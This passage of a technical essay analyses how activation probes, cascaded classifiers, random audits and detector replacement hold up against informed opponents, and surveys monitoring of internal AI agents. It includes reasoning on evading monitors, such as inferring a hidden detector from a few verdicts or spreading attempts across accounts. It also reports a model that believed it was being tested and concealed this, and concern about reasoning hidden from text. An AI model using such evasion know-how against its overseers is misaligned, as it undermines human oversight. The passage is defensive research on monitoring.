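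Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Before the probe, 8.27% of all attempts succeeded. With it, only 0.56% succeeded without being flagged. The result was uneven across tasks, which matters because an opponent needs only one unflagged success. Of the 88 harmful tasks, 77 had at least one successful attack before the probe, and 16 still had at least one that the probe missed.

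If each attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of succeeding unnoticed, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 43% chance of doing so at least once. However, the probe flagged about 14 successful attacks for each one it missed, so a company that tracks alarms by account would often have a warning before the first unnoticed success, unless the attacker spread the attempts over many accounts.

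The attacking system had never received feedback from the probe, so the replay could not show how well the probe resists an attacker that adapts to it. Alfano and colleagues also leave open whether the probe would work on a model that deliberately tries to evade monitoring, especially if developers use the probe's scores in training.

### Secrecy, random choice and replacement

Even if the evidence is predictable, a developer can try to hide which detector is in use. Keeping the weights and threshold secret works against users who see only the model's answers, until the details leak or users infer them from the detector's verdicts. Each visible refusal or acceptance reveals at most one bit, and identifying one direction among a hundred takes less than seven bits, so as few as seven verdicts could in principle be enough. If the detector only alerts staff, users can't see its verdicts, but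 the flagged responses still reach them.

Publishing a defence's design does not necessarily make it ineffective. Cunningham and colleagues describe their production system in detail, including the weights that combine the two scores, but a user would still lack the probe's own weights and the model's activations.

A developer can also pick a detector at random for each request. An attack that evades half of the detectors in the pool then has a 50% chance of success on each attempt and an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Running every detector would stop it each time, so random selection makes sense mainly when running them all takes too much compute or causes too many false alarms. Compute is rarely the reason for using random selection with probes, which need very little of it. Picking one detector at random for each account prevents users from retrying to get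 a different one, but gives each user a fixed detector to study. If the detectors share their weaknesses, an attack that evades one evades nearly all of them, and random selection adds little protection.

Random audits are a better use of chance in a cascade. The developer sends a small random share of all traffic to the second stage, whatever the probe's score. If the share is 1%, there is a 63% chance that the audit will include at least one of 100 harmful exchanges, even if all of them evade the probe. Knowing the probe's location does not help an opponent avoid the audit, although the second stage still has to recognise the harm. The developer can also use the audit to estimate how much the first stage misses.

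Replacing a detector makes an opponent's knowledge out of date only if the new one differs from the old. In the linear model, take the weak signal with |*μ*|² = 2 and fit two probes in turn on fresh sets of 1,000 examples of each class. If the requirement has left 15 dimensions, the expected cosine between the probes is about

2 / (2 + 2 × 15/1,000) ≈ 0.985

An opponent who learned the first probe would know almost everything about the second. In the full space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between the two probes would be only about 0.2, but each would have an AUROC of 0.67 instead of 0.84. These full-space probes would differ because both are poor estimates of the same direction. Replacing a probe helps more when the developer adds examples of recent attacks or switches to another kind of evidence. The protection then lasts until opponents have studied the new detector.

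None of these measures does much against someone who has the model's weights and can fit their own probe. Secrecy and random choice also do little against a training process that receives the detector's score, but replacement can help, as it did in the short runs with refitted probes.

### Tests with informed opponents

A test in which the attackers know nothing about a defence measures both how robust the defence is and how well its design is hidden. Only the robustness is sure to remain after a leak. A developer can separate the two effects by giving one group of testers the full design and another group only what the public knows. The difference between their results estimates how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

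The studies above differ widely in how much their attackers could learn. Alfano and colleagues replayed old attacks, and Kramár and colleagues had each attack rewritten once. The testers in the Constitutional Classifiers study could see how the defended model responded, try again, and earn up to $35,000, so theirs was the most demanding of these tests, although they worked only through prompts. The attackers' resources also mattered. In the paid programme, no single attack defeated the cascade of two text classifiers on all eight questions, but expert testers outside the programme later did so with substantial effort and automated tools.

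A developer can't simply offer a reward for honest attempts when the opponent is the model itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews what the agents did, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI checks the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers act as opponents. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

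A newer kind of detector might fail in different cases from a probe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both models receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activation matches the original more closely. Nobody has to choose a direction or label examples of deception first, so the method does not start from a list of conditions that an outsider could reason from. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, a plausible description can be wrong, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful descriptions.

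In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team sees a more urgent need for monitors that read activations because it is concerned that more of a model's thinking now takes place without appearing in its text. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A monitor that translates activations into text could be a valuable second detector even if it were unreliable. If it missed half of all harmful cases, independently of a probe, adding it would halve the number that escaped detection. But it would read the same activations as the probe, so the two might miss the same cases, and a developer would have to test for this using attacks aimed at both.
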